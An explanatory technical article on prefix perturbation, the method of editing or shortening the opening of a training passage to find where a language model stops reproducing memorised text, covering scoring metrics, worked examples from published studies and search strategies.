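# Prefix perturbation: finding the token where a language model stops reproducing memorised text

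## Memorised text, prefixes and how a match is scored

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or runs of white space, all from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but given the opening of certain training passages, it will produce the rest word for word.

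A language model that has memorised training text verbatim can expose personal data or reproduce copyrighted work. Memorisation also makes it hard to tell whether a good answer reflects generalisation or a stored text. Researchers can't simply look a passage up in the weights, so they study memorisation through the model's inputs and outputs. In one such method, prefix perturbation, the experimenter changes or removes tokens in the opening of a passage that the model reproduces, then records where the output first differs from the training text. If changing one token stops the recall, that token seems to be part of what triggers it. The strength of this evidence depends on which passages are chosen and how the output is scored.

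### The prefix test

The usual definition of memorised text comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* from *p* under greedy decoding. The paper gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the number when prompted with the first four words, the number is extractable.

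Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The same prefix therefore always yields the same continuation, so if the continuation changes after an edit, the edit caused the change. However, choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable continuation overall. Carlini and colleagues tested how much this matters by using beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations and compares them. With 100 candidates, they extracted under 2 percentage points more on average than with greedy decoding, and at most 5.6 points more.

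The founding study of prefix perturbation on memorised paragraphs, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), applied this test to passages of 100 tokens. It gave the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and counted a passage as memorised only if the model's next 50 tokens all matched the true continuation. Fifty tokens of the training data average about 127 characters or 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence. The 50-and-50 split is common in the field, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes, but Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) used 32 and 32 in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also uses the exact-match test, to count how many passages a model can still reproduce after some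 of its parts are removed.

The length of the prefix affects whether a passage counts as memorised. A short prefix may allow many reasonable continuations, and a very long one may make the task trivial. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their evaluation passages from one model with 6 billion parameters (individual weights) when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they gave it 450. So "memorised" always refers to a prefix of a certain length, and a passage that fails the test may still be in the model.

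A match also doesn't prove that the model memorised one particular passage. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a model family with a different training set. It completed about 6% of them correctly, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the text. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) addresses this problem by dividing the probability of a continuation given its prompt by its probability without the prompt. "United States of America" gets a low score because it is likely even without a specific prompt. A model should also keep producing text like this after most edits to the prefix, for reasons that have little to do with recall.

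### Exact match and negative log-likelihood

Write the tokens of a training passage as $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$, and the tokens that the model generates from the first 50 of them as $y_1, \dots, y_{50}$. The exact match score (EM) is the number of generated tokens that agree with the training text before the first mismatch:

$$\mathrm{EM} = \max\{\, m \in \{0,\dots,50\} : y_j = x_{50+j} \text{ for every } j \le m \,\}$$

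A memorised passage has an EM of 50. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how probable the true continuation is under the model, whether or not the model would produce it:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A lower score is better, and a model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would score 0. The terms after the bar mean that at each step the model gets the true text up to that point, even where its own output would already have differed from it.

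In an invented example with one word per token, the prefix is "The harbour office opens at nine and" and the true continuation is "closes at noon on Sundays". If the model generates "closes at six on Sundays", EM is 2, because counting stops at the third word, which doesn't match. The model gives the five true words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 2.30, 0.36 and 0.11, and the average, the NLL, is 0.62. If the model had given "noon" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.1, "noon" would have been its top choice, EM would have been 5, the maximum, and the NLL would have been 0.26.

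The two scores can also disagree, because EM depends on which token ranks first and NLL on how much probability the true token has. If the first true word gets 0.45 and another word gets 0.5, EM is 0. But if the other four true words get 0.95 each, the NLL is only 0.20, lower than for the passage that the model reproduced in full. Conversely, one real passage that Stoehr and colleagues list as memorised, a newsletter sign-up form, has an NLL of 1.07, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.34 per token, yet the true token ranked first fifty times in a row. This suggests that some memorised passages have little margin, and that a small disturbance could stop the model reproducing them.

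The memorisation score in Chen and colleagues is the share of positions at which the output and training text agree, wherever those positions are. "Closes at six on Sundays" scores 4 out of 5. EM is more useful for finding where an output departs from the training text, because it is itself a position. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a study of a Portuguese text collection, uses a score similar to EM that counts leading words instead of tokens.

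### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised a convenient picture in which each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component of every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for each vocabulary item, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

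Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head has four weight matrices. The query matrix produces a vector for the current position and the key matrix produces one for each position up to and including it; the better a key fits the query, the more attention weight that position gets. The value matrix determines what information the head takes from each position, and the output matrix determines how the weighted sum enters the residual stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head's output at position *i* is

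$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is here the residual stream at position *j* and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The other block is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It works on one position at a time, passing the stream through an input matrix, a non-linear function and an output matrix.

Only attention moves information between token positions. If changing the 20th token of a prefix alters the 55th token of the text, the effect must pass through one or more attention heads, which is why so much of the research into where a model recalls memorised text focuses on them. Heads read only from the current and earlier positions, so an edit cannot affect anything computed at positions before it.

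A gradient is the rate at which one number, here usually the NLL, changes when another number inside the model changes very slightly. If the gradient of the NLL with respect to some weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the NLL by about 0.003. Researchers take gradients with respect to weights or activations. Weights are the same for every text and position, so their gradients can be used to locate a place in the model but not in the passage. Activations are the values the model computes for one text at one position, so their gradients can also be used to locate a place in the passage. A single forward and backward pass yields all of these gradients. However, they describe the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a larger change.

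Activation patching actually makes the change. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, stores its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the stored one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If pasting one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Pasting from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the original behaviour, and pasting the other way tests whether that behaviour depends on it. For memorised text, the intact prefix and the edited prefix are a natural pair of prompts.

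### GPT-Neo 125M and the Pile

Checking whether an output matches the training data requires access to that data, which most developers do not release. Much of the field has therefore worked on a few older open models. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found the GPT-Neo and Pythia families to be the most common choices. Both were trained mainly on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code from 22 sources. Stoehr and colleagues chose the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. With 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, it is small enough to inspect one matrix at a time, but it still memorises a good deal of text.

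Their passages came from a sample of the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had prepared, with a count of how often each passage occurs. They removed passages containing any of about ten words that were far too common in the sample, including "license", "copyright", "href", "software" and "TripAdvisor". They also removed passages in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, mostly white space. That left 13,450. (The paper says the source had 10,000 passages, which cannot be right if 13,450 survived, but its later counts are consistent with one another.) Of these, 442 had an EM of 50 and became the memorised set, and 12,422 had an EM of 10 or less and became the non-memorised set. The remaining 586 belong to neither. Chen and colleagues found that scores also cluster at the two ends in 20 newer models, so the dividing lines are less arbitrary than they might look. The memorised set is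 about 3% of the filtered passages, but that is not an estimate of how much of the Pile the model has memorised, because the filters removed some of the most repetitive text.

Even after filtering, the memorised examples Stoehr and colleagues print are two pieces of web-page code, two newsletter sign-up forms and a baseball trademark notice. Repetition explains much of this. Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of extraction rises steadily with the number of copies in the training data, and that the passages memorised by their models of every size were mostly code snippets and heavily duplicated text such as open-source licences. Predictability probably also contributes. Stoehr and colleagues noticed that selecting by NLL instead of EM gave even more code, and suggested that code has fewer acceptable alternative wordings.

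The pattern weakens in later models. Chen and colleagues classed about 75% of the memorised text in Pythia as structural (code, mathematics and similar text), but only 40 to 49% in the newer OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models. These percentages reflect the study's choices as well as the models, because it drew the same number of passages from each domain, left out five copyrighted components of the Pile, and counted a mixed category in OLMo 2 as free text. Still, the drop is large enough to call for caution in applying results from sign-up forms to novels or private letters.

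### What an edit is meant to find

The scores show that a model can reproduce a passage from its prefix, but not which parts of the prefix the recall depends on. Recall might depend almost entirely on a few distinctive words, or it might require the whole context or any sufficiently large part of it. Changing a token tests this by showing whether the model still produces the same continuation. A token whose change stops recall is often called a trigger, although the word implies more about causes than one successful edit can show.

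Reports of such experiments involve three positions that are easy to confuse. The first is the edited token, which the researcher chooses from the prefix. The second is the position where the new output first differs from the old one. The third is the position whose replacement changes the continuation most, and Stoehr and colleagues reserve the term "perturbed token" for it. For example, if the prefix of a memorised passage occupies positions 1 to 50 and the continuation 51 to 100, a researcher might replace token 30 and find that the output first changes at position 58.

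The first changed token, called the impact token, is at position 58. It is in the output and is a result of the experiment. For a memorised passage, its position follows from the score. Here the edited prefix has an EM of 7, so the eighth generated token is the first to change. For a passage that the model never reproduced, the score does not give the impact token's position, because the unedited output already differed from the training text.

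*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) finds the divergence point by shortening the prefix step by step, without replacing any tokens, until the model no longer continues it with the training text. If the first 24 tokens still lead to recall, but after the first 23 the model's top prediction is a different word from the one in the training text, the divergence point is position 24. In one passage, the training data has a full stop after "is a South Korean fencer", but when the prefix is cut off there, the model's top prediction is "who". The divergence point lies inside the original prefix, which the model was given in the full-length test and did not have to generate. It may not be a token whose replacement would have stopped the recall.

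## Changing one prefix token at a time

To find out which prefix tokens a memorised passage depends on, Stoehr and colleagues changed them one by one. For each passage the procedure runs as follows:

1. Replace one of the 50 prefix tokens with a random token from the vocabulary, leaving the other 49 as they were.
2. Generate 50 tokens from the edited prefix by greedy decoding.
3. Record how far EM and NLL have moved from their values for the unedited prefix.
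4. Put the original token back and move on to the next position.

After 50 rounds, every position has an EM score and an NLL score. The token with the largest effect is the one whose edit changes the scores most, and the output from that round contains the first changed token. Sometimes several edits each reduce EM to 0, and then only NLL can rank them.

Because step 4 restores the token, each score reflects one change to an otherwise intact prefix. The procedure therefore can't detect two tokens that affect the output only when both are changed.

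A single pass over the edited prefix followed by the true continuation gives both EM and NLL without generating any text, because the model's output is the same as the true text until the first mismatch. Generation takes longer, but it shows what the model writes instead of the true text.

### The "email" example

In the passage that Stoehr and colleagues plot, replacing the single token "email" lowered EM by 45, even though that token is about 20 tokens before the output begins. In memorised passages, they often found a few distinctive tokens, some of them early in the prefix, that could each lower EM by as much as 45. They suspect that these tokens have this effect partly because they are rare.

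The passage is almost certainly the sign-up form for The D.C. Brief, a newsletter from *TIME* magazine, which the paper also prints in full. "Email" occurs twice in its prefix, first in "Please enter a valid email address" and again at the end, in "promotional offers via email from". If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the prefix is exactly 50 tokens long, with "email" at positions 30 and 49. Only the one at position 30 is about 20 tokens from the output, so replacing it must have disrupted recall, even though the other "email" was still near the end of the prompt.

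The memorised continuation starts "TIME. You can unsubscribe at any time." A fall of 45 leaves an EM of 5, so the model still produced the first five tokens, roughly "TIME. You can unsubscribe", before diverging from the training text. The edited token is at position 30 and the first changed token is at position 56, 26 positions later.

The paper also prints an altered continuation for this form, which begins "icon.com/dccbrief" and describes The D.C. Brief as a weekly newsletter with news from the Washington area. This can't be the output of the "email" edit, because it differs from the training text at the first token, which means an EM of 0 and a fall of 50. It looks more like the result of an edit at the end of the prefix, since "icon.com" would be a natural continuation if a fragment of a web address had replaced "from". It is still a good illustration of how a model continues after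 it stops reproducing a memorised passage.

Stoehr and colleagues describe the altered continuations as mostly valid in grammar and meaning, and even as admissible paraphrases. The newsletter example is roughly valid, but it isn't a paraphrase, because the original text sets out terms of use and the altered text advertises a newsletter. The altered version of their baseball trademark notice is less coherent. It keeps the legal tone but mentions a "breakdown" that "may loom" and the logo of "the Koehlers". Even loosely fluent output is useful evidence, because gibberish might have meant that the random token had disrupted the model's language processing in general. A readable continuation on the same subject suggests that the model still processed most of the prompt correctly and lost only the memorised wording.

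### Effects by position

Stoehr and colleagues also averaged the fall in EM at each prefix position, over 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised passages. EM fell more when the changed token was closer to the output. One would expect this of any text, memorised or not, because the last few words of a prompt restrict what can grammatically come next. A large effect at position 49 may therefore have little to do with memory, but a large effect from an early token, such as the first "email", is much harder to explain by grammar.

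Memorised passages lost less EM on average than non-memorised ones. Non-memorised passages have an EM of at most 10 against the training text, so they have little to lose by that measure. The comparison therefore only makes sense if EM here counts how much of the model's own unedited output survives, which starts at 50 for every passage. The paper uses that baseline for non-memorised passages in a later experiment, and presumably used it here too. If so, edits divert the model less easily from memorised text than from text it is making up. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorised continuation has many alternatives that are about equally likely, so a small change is enough to switch the model to one of them. By contrast, *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) hypothesises that memorised text is more fragile, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, measured larger losses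 for it when they scored outputs against the training text.

Each point on the position curves averages 50 passages, with one random replacement per passage. That is enough to show a broad trend towards the end of the prefix, but it is a poor guide to any individual passage, where a single token such as "email" can matter far more than the tokens on either side.

### The minimal edit

The "email" result shows that one change can be enough to stop recall. For other passages it may take two changes, or ten. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{50})$ be the prefix of a memorised passage, $V$ the vocabulary and $x'$ any sequence of 50 tokens from $V$. The number of changed tokens is

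$$d(x, x') = \left|\{\, i : x'_i \neq x_i \,\}\right|$$

Write $\mathrm{EM}(x')$ for the exact match score when the model starts from $x'$, still counted against the true continuation. For a threshold $\tau$ between 1 and 50, the size of the minimal edit is

$$k_\tau(x) = \min\{\, d(x, x') : x' \in V^{50},\ \mathrm{EM}(x') < \tau \,\}$$

Any $x'$ that reaches this minimum is a minimal edit, and a passage may have many. The threshold determines what counts as stopping recall. With $\tau = 50$, a single wrong token anywhere in the output is enough. With $\tau = 11$, the edit must push the passage into the range that Stoehr and colleagues call non-memorised. The "email" edit left an EM of 5, so $k_\tau = 1$ for every threshold from 6 to 50.

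A weakness of this definition is that many passages probably have a minimal edit of size 1 simply because a random word in the last position makes the continuation ungrammatical. An experimenter looking for triggers earlier in the prefix can exclude the last few tokens from editing.

How hard is it to find a minimal edit? According to Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo*, the documentation page for this model family, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each position then has 50,256 possible replacements, and the number of ways to change exactly $k$ tokens is

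$$N_k = \binom{50}{k} \times 50{,}256^{\,k}$$

Changing one token gives 2,512,800 possible prefixes. At an assumed speed of 1,000 prefixes per second, testing them all would take about 42 minutes. Changing two tokens gives 1,225 pairs of positions and about 2.5 billion pairs of replacement tokens for each, or 3.1 trillion prefixes. Testing those for a single passage would take 98 years at the same speed. Shorter prefixes don't help much: at 30 tokens, the low end of the range that Lasy and colleagues give as usual, there are still 1.1 trillion two-edit prefixes. Newer models have larger vocabularies, which makes the search longer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, the number of two-edit prefixes is about 27 times larger.

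It is therefore practical to prove that no single replacement stops the recall of a given passage, at least in a small model. Proving the same for pairs of replacements is impractical unless most pairs can be ruled out in advance.

The 2024 experiment tried only 50 of the 2.5 million single edits, one random replacement per position, so it was not a search of this kind. Finding an edit that stops recall proves that one edit suffices, but finding none among those 50 is only weak evidence that no such edit exists. Suppose that 2% of the vocabulary would stop recall at each position. More than 50,000 single edits would then work, yet the chance that all 50 random draws miss them is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%.

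Drawing ten replacements per position instead of one reduces the chance of missing every working edit in this example to below 1 in 20,000. Rarer working replacements require more draws. If only 1% of tokens at one position would stop recall, it takes about 300 draws there to have a 95% chance of finding one. Repeated draws also help show whether recall stopped because the original token was removed or because of the token that replaced it. If nearly every substitute for "email" stops recall, the loss of "email" is the likely reason. If only one in twenty does, the particular substitute may matter more.

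### Other ways to edit a prefix

Every edit changes more than the experimenter would like, so different edits are useful for ruling out different explanations.

| Edit | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | One token, and usually the sense of the sentence | Prefix length; every other token and its position |
| Several draws per position | The replacement token | The position under test |
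| Replacement by a similar word | The exact wording | Roughly the meaning; the length only if both words have the same number of tokens |
| Deletion | One token goes; later tokens move forward | The other tokens and their order |
| Insertion | Two neighbours move apart; later tokens move back | All the original tokens and their order |
| Text before the prefix | The wider context; the position of the whole prefix | The prefix itself, including which tokens are neighbours |
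| Reordering | The places of two or more tokens | Prefix length and the set of tokens |
| Greedy search over sets | One more token at each step | The edits from earlier steps |

Replacing a word with a random token removes the word and adds nonsense at the same time. Replacing it with a synonym tests whether the model needs the exact word to recall the text or only a similar meaning. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. When the prompt says that Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, "were proud to say that ...", the model continues with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a blog post on the same research, lists several altered prompts that still produce the memorised line, including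 one that swaps "Mr" and "Mrs" and one in which "The Dursley family" were "pleased to declare" it. But changing only "proud" to "glad" made the model write that they were "only too delighted to have the young man staying with them".

According to the paper's appendix, replacing a token with a similar word preserved recall more often than replacing it with a random one. Replacing "email" with a random token stopped recall, but "mail" might not have. If "mail" had preserved recall, the trigger would be closer to the idea of an email address than to the token itself.

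In the same paper, the researchers replaced each word of a 50-token prompt for GPT-Neo 125M, one at a time, with about ten similar words from ChatGPT. They had first tried to make the model forget certain passages, and wanted to know whether any reworded prompt would make the model reproduce them. They therefore kept the longest match over all the variants, whereas a search for triggers looks for the shortest. The method depends on good synonyms, but in a Shakespeare sonnet "thereby" became "thereThrough".

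**Deletion.** Removing a token avoids the nonsense word but shifts everything after it. This changes the input to GPT-Neo, which uses absolute position embeddings and so combines each token's vector with one that encodes its position. Deleting token 30 therefore alters the input at positions 30 to 49, even though the remaining words are the same. Position can affect recall by itself. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, cites earlier work in which recall was strongest from the first tokens of the context window and weakened as the prefix moved away from the start. That work, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), also retrained a model so that it could not attend to the marker at the beginning of a document. Recall from the start of the window barely changed, which suggests that the marker was not the cause of the stronger recall there. These experiments moved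 prefixes by 50 tokens or more, so a shift of one place may have very little effect. Replacing the same token instead of deleting it is a simple check. If only the deletion stops recall, the shift may be the cause.

*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) tested deletion on a much larger scale, using Pythia 6.9B and 100,000 sampled training passages. Removing or masking even a few random tokens in a 50-token prompt sharply reduced the share of passages that the model completed exactly. A few passages became extractable only after the prompt was altered. Cutting a run of tokens off the front also deletes tokens, but it tests how much context the model needs to recall a passage, not which token matters.

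**Insertion.** Inserting a token keeps the whole prefix and separates only two neighbouring tokens. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) put a full stop after every tenth word of texts that Pythia 1B had memorised. The model still predicted nearly all the words correctly, except those directly after a full stop. In one text, it predicted "blood" with certainty after "tears and", but with a full stop between "and" and "blood", its prediction was split evenly between "blood" and "sweat". Slonski attributes this to the model retrieving each memorised word largely through the word just before it. The model could recover in this test because it received the true text after each mistake. Under greedy decoding, its own wrong word would have become part of the context, and the same full stop at the end of a prefix could reduce EM to 0, which would exaggerate how much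 the model had forgotten.

Adding text before an unchanged prefix disrupts extraction less than changing the prefix itself. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, random strings of letters and digits before the prompt prevented fewer extractions than noise inside it. Slonski found that putting "Here is a random text" before a memorised speech left the NLL at 0.15, while placing the speech in the middle of an unrelated book raised it to 0.66. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) put either a related or an unrelated document before each of 50,000 prefixes and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a 32-token continuation as extractable if its total log-probability was above −16, an average probability of about 0.61 per token. The added documents stopped extraction more often than they started it, and longer prefixes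 were more stable. Nearly all the changes were in passages already close to the threshold. The same is probably true of edits within the prefix, so a passage close to the threshold may appear to have many triggers simply because almost any edit moves it across.

**Reordering.** Swapping tokens keeps all the words, so it can show whether recall depends on their order or only on their presence. Zhang and colleagues applied four operations (shuffling, deletion, insertion and replacement) to the same 32-token prefixes, using Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. In the largest model, going from 2 edits to 16 raised entropy from 2.3 to 3.8 for shuffling and from 2.6 to 3.5 for replacement, with deletion and insertion in between. Zhang and colleagues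 take this as a sign that equal numbers of edits cause nearly equal disruption. The effects are only roughly similar, though, and whether the numbers of edits are equal depends on how they are counted, since one swap moves two tokens. The smallest number of edits they tested was 2, so the experiment can't show what a single change does.

### Searching for edits that work together

When no single edit stops recall, the experimenter has to look for sets of edits. Exhaustive search is impractical even for pairs, so most methods build the set one token at a time. These methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are small changes to a text that make a model fail. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a plain greedy search that scores changes at every position and makes the most damaging ones first. A faster version ranks the words by importance once, for example by how much the score changes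 when a placeholder replaces each word, and then edits them in that order. Beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step instead of one.

According to *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), the number of trials grows with the square of the number of words in plain greedy search, but only in proportion to the number of words in the ranked version. For a prefix of 50 words with ten candidate substitutes each, the ranked version needs at most about 550 trials, while plain greedy search needs 12,750 if it continues until every word has changed. With so few candidates, even testing every pair of substitutions takes only 122,500 trials, though a failure would show only that no pair from this list works.

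Gradients can help choose which edits to test. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), which alters texts to make them harder to translate, shortlists the 200 pairs of position and new token with the largest gradients. It tests candidates from that list and keeps the best 50 texts for the next round. For a GPT-Neo prefix, 200 candidates would be fewer than 1 in 12,000 of the possible single edits. The shortlist can miss a replacement that works, because gradients describe the effect of very small changes.

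Greedy search has trouble when either of two tokens is enough for recall, because changing only one has little effect and gives the search no basis for choosing it. Later edits can also sometimes undo the effect of earlier ones. In the Harry Potter example, changing "Dursley" to "Weasley" stopped the model from reproducing the memorised line, and it wrote instead that the couple were expecting their first child. When the prompt also had the Weasleys "residing at four Privet Drive" and dropped the word "that", the model reproduced the line again.

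Most of these methods also do not aim for the smallest set of edits. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) makes this point about the usual greedy searches and tries a genetic algorithm instead, which combines and varies successful candidates over many rounds. A set of five edits that stops recall proves only that the smallest such set has five or fewer. The experimenter can lower this limit by restoring the five tokens one at a time and keeping each restoration that does not bring recall back. The remaining edits are all necessary within that set, but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the prefix.

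## Shortening the prefix until recall fails

An experimenter can also remove tokens from the prefix instead of changing them, and measure how many can be removed before the model stops reproducing the passage. Removing tokens from the front keeps the words nearest the continuation and tests how much earlier text the model needs for recall. Removing them from the end takes away those nearest words, so the model has to regenerate them before it can continue.

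### Finding the divergence point

Lasy and colleagues started with about 16 million passages from the Wikipedia part of the Pile and kept the 4,047 that GPT-Neo 125M reproduced in full, about one in 4,000. They then shortened each prefix from the end until the BLEU score of the model's continuation, measured against the training text, fell below 0.3. They don't say outright that they cut from the end, but the shortened contexts they print are openings of biographies with the last words missing.

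Researchers developed BLEU to compare machine translations with human ones. It looks for runs of tokens that two texts share, wherever in the text they occur. If $p_n$ is the share of the output's *n*-token runs that also appear in the reference text, the standard version is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. A run counts only as often as the reference contains it, so repeating one correct phrase doesn't help. Identical texts score 1. A 50-token continuation that matches for its first 16 tokens and shares nothing with the training text after that scores just under 0.3.

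Lasy and colleagues preferred BLEU to exact matching (EM) because it is less sensitive to minor variations. If the model adds one extra word after the first word of a 50-token continuation but otherwise reproduces the text, EM is only 1. The memorisation score, which compares the texts position by position, is about 0.02, because everything after the extra word is shifted by one place. BLEU is about 0.96, which is closer to how a reader would judge the output.

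One of the paper's examples is a short biography of Franz Beckert. When the prefix stops after "who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics.", the training text continues with the heading "References" and the line "Category:1907 births". The model instead writes another sentence about Beckert's life, beginning "Beckert was born in Berlin, Germany", and the BLEU score is 0.02. The model would have reproduced the rest if the prefix had included slightly more of the original text, enough to show that the article was about to end. Wikipedia has many short sports biographies with this layout, and the birth year is probably in the brackets after Beckert's name, so the model may be able to produce much of this continuation from the format alone.

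If recall requires an exact match, running the model once over the intact prefix finds the boundary faster than repeatedly shortening it. The divergence point is the last position where the model's top prediction differs from the training text. An opening that includes the training token at that position is enough, because the model predicts every later token correctly. Any shorter opening fails, because even if the model regenerated the text up to that position, greedy decoding would produce the wrong token there.

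BLEU can put the boundary earlier, because a continuation can diverge from the training text, match it again later and still score well. In a biography of the wrestler József Farkas, the model's top prediction after "He competed" is "in", where the training text has "at". If the preposition were the only difference, BLEU would stay close to 1 and the shortening would continue. Presumably the rest of the continuation changed too.

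The divergence point is where the training text contains something that the model would not have predicted by itself. For example, in the text about Fazalur Rehman, a field hockey player, the model's top prediction after "is a Pakistani" is "politician", but the training text has "field". Once the model has "field", it predicts "hockey". Lasy and colleagues used such pairs of contexts, one on each side of the divergence point, to search for circuits.

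### How much of the prefix is enough

Chen and colleagues measured how far they could shorten prefixes in 20 models from six families: Pythia, StarCoder, OpenLLaMA and three generations of OLMo. For passages that a model reproduced in full from 32 tokens, they looked for the smallest number of context tokens, $n_{\min}$, that still produced the whole memorised sequence. The compression ratio is

$$r = \frac{n_{\min}}{32}$$

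so a passage that needs only 16 tokens has a ratio of 0.5. Pythia and StarCoder had the lowest ratios, often 0.5 or less. In most families the ratio fell as models grew to about 7 billion parameters. It then often levelled off between 7 and 13 billion, notably in Pythia and OLMo 2, and fell again at 32 billion.

Chen and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign that the model has memorised a sequence firmly, but it could also mean that the sequence is easy to continue. StarCoder trained only on code, and most of the memorised text in Pythia is structural too, so a few tokens of a standard file header may be enough to predict the rest. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* gives some support for this. Longer prompts uncovered more memorised continuations of 50 tokens, but they helped less with four-token names such as "United States of America".

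The meaning of the ratio also depends on which end of the prefix the tokens are removed from, and Chen and colleagues do not specify this. If they cut from the end, a ratio of 0.5 means the model can regenerate the second half of the prefix and then the continuation. If they cut from the front, it means the 16 tokens nearest the continuation are enough for the model to reproduce it.

The opening of a long text can prompt recall better than a longer prefix taken from further in. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports experiments on models trained on book passages of 8,192 tokens, each of which filled the whole context window. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on each of 500 passages 128 times. Given only the first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the passages. When the prefix started 64 or 128 tokens into the passage, lengthening it improved recall but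 never fully made up for the missing opening.

In the smaller models, a longer prefix taken from the start of the passage reduced recall. This seems to contradict the finding by Carlini and colleagues that more context makes extraction easier, but they tested continuations of 50 tokens, while the book experiment used 500. Each longer prefix in the book experiment was also followed by a later stretch of the book, so the lower score may reflect the text that the model had to recall as well as the length of the prompt.

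More context also can't bring back text that the model never memorised. *Apertus* trained its models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that the model doesn't learn long unbroken sequences. Recall stayed at baseline for prefixes of every length from 50 to 5,000 tokens.

### Nearby tokens and wider context

When a model correctly continues ordinary text from a short prefix, it is hard to tell whether it has memorised the passage or the next words are just easy to guess. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models on random strings, usually 1,024 letters long. Unless a model has memorised such a string, it cannot predict the next letter better than by guessing from how common each letter is.

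To test whether the model recalled a letter, they kept the *k* letters immediately before it and replaced everything earlier with random letters from the same alphabet. They repeated this with ten different random replacements and counted the letter as recalled if it was the model's most frequent prediction. The main experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text.

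After 5 or 10 passes over the string, accuracy was very low regardless of how many nearby letters remained, because the model was still only guessing letters from the alphabet. Accuracy began to rise substantially from the 15th pass. From the 30th pass, with an alphabet of 26 letters, nearby prefixes shorter than 5 to 10% of the string (roughly 50 to 100 letters) gave close to 100% accuracy. As training went on, the model needed fewer nearby letters to reach the same accuracy.

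Short prefixes worked less well with smaller alphabets, probably because nearby letters are then less likely to identify a single place in the string. With an alphabet of $\ell$ letters, a run of *k* letters occurs by chance at about $1{,}000/\ell^k$ other places. For 26 letters and a run of three, that is about 0.06, so the run is usually unique. With a two-letter alphabet, a run must be 14 letters long to be equally distinctive. This may also explain why a rare word in a sign-up form matters more to recall than a common one.

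The nearby letters weren't enough on their own, though. Accuracy fell when Speicher and colleagues replaced the earlier text with a single repeated letter, and fell sharply when they removed that text altogether. Halving or doubling the amount of random earlier text made no difference. The earlier text had to look like the rest of the string, but it didn't have to contain the right letters. Speicher and colleagues think the model uses it to estimate how common each letter is.

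Models that had not been trained on any other text beforehand mostly did little better than guessing when given short nearby prefixes. This suggests that pretraining on ordinary text leads models to rely on recent tokens.

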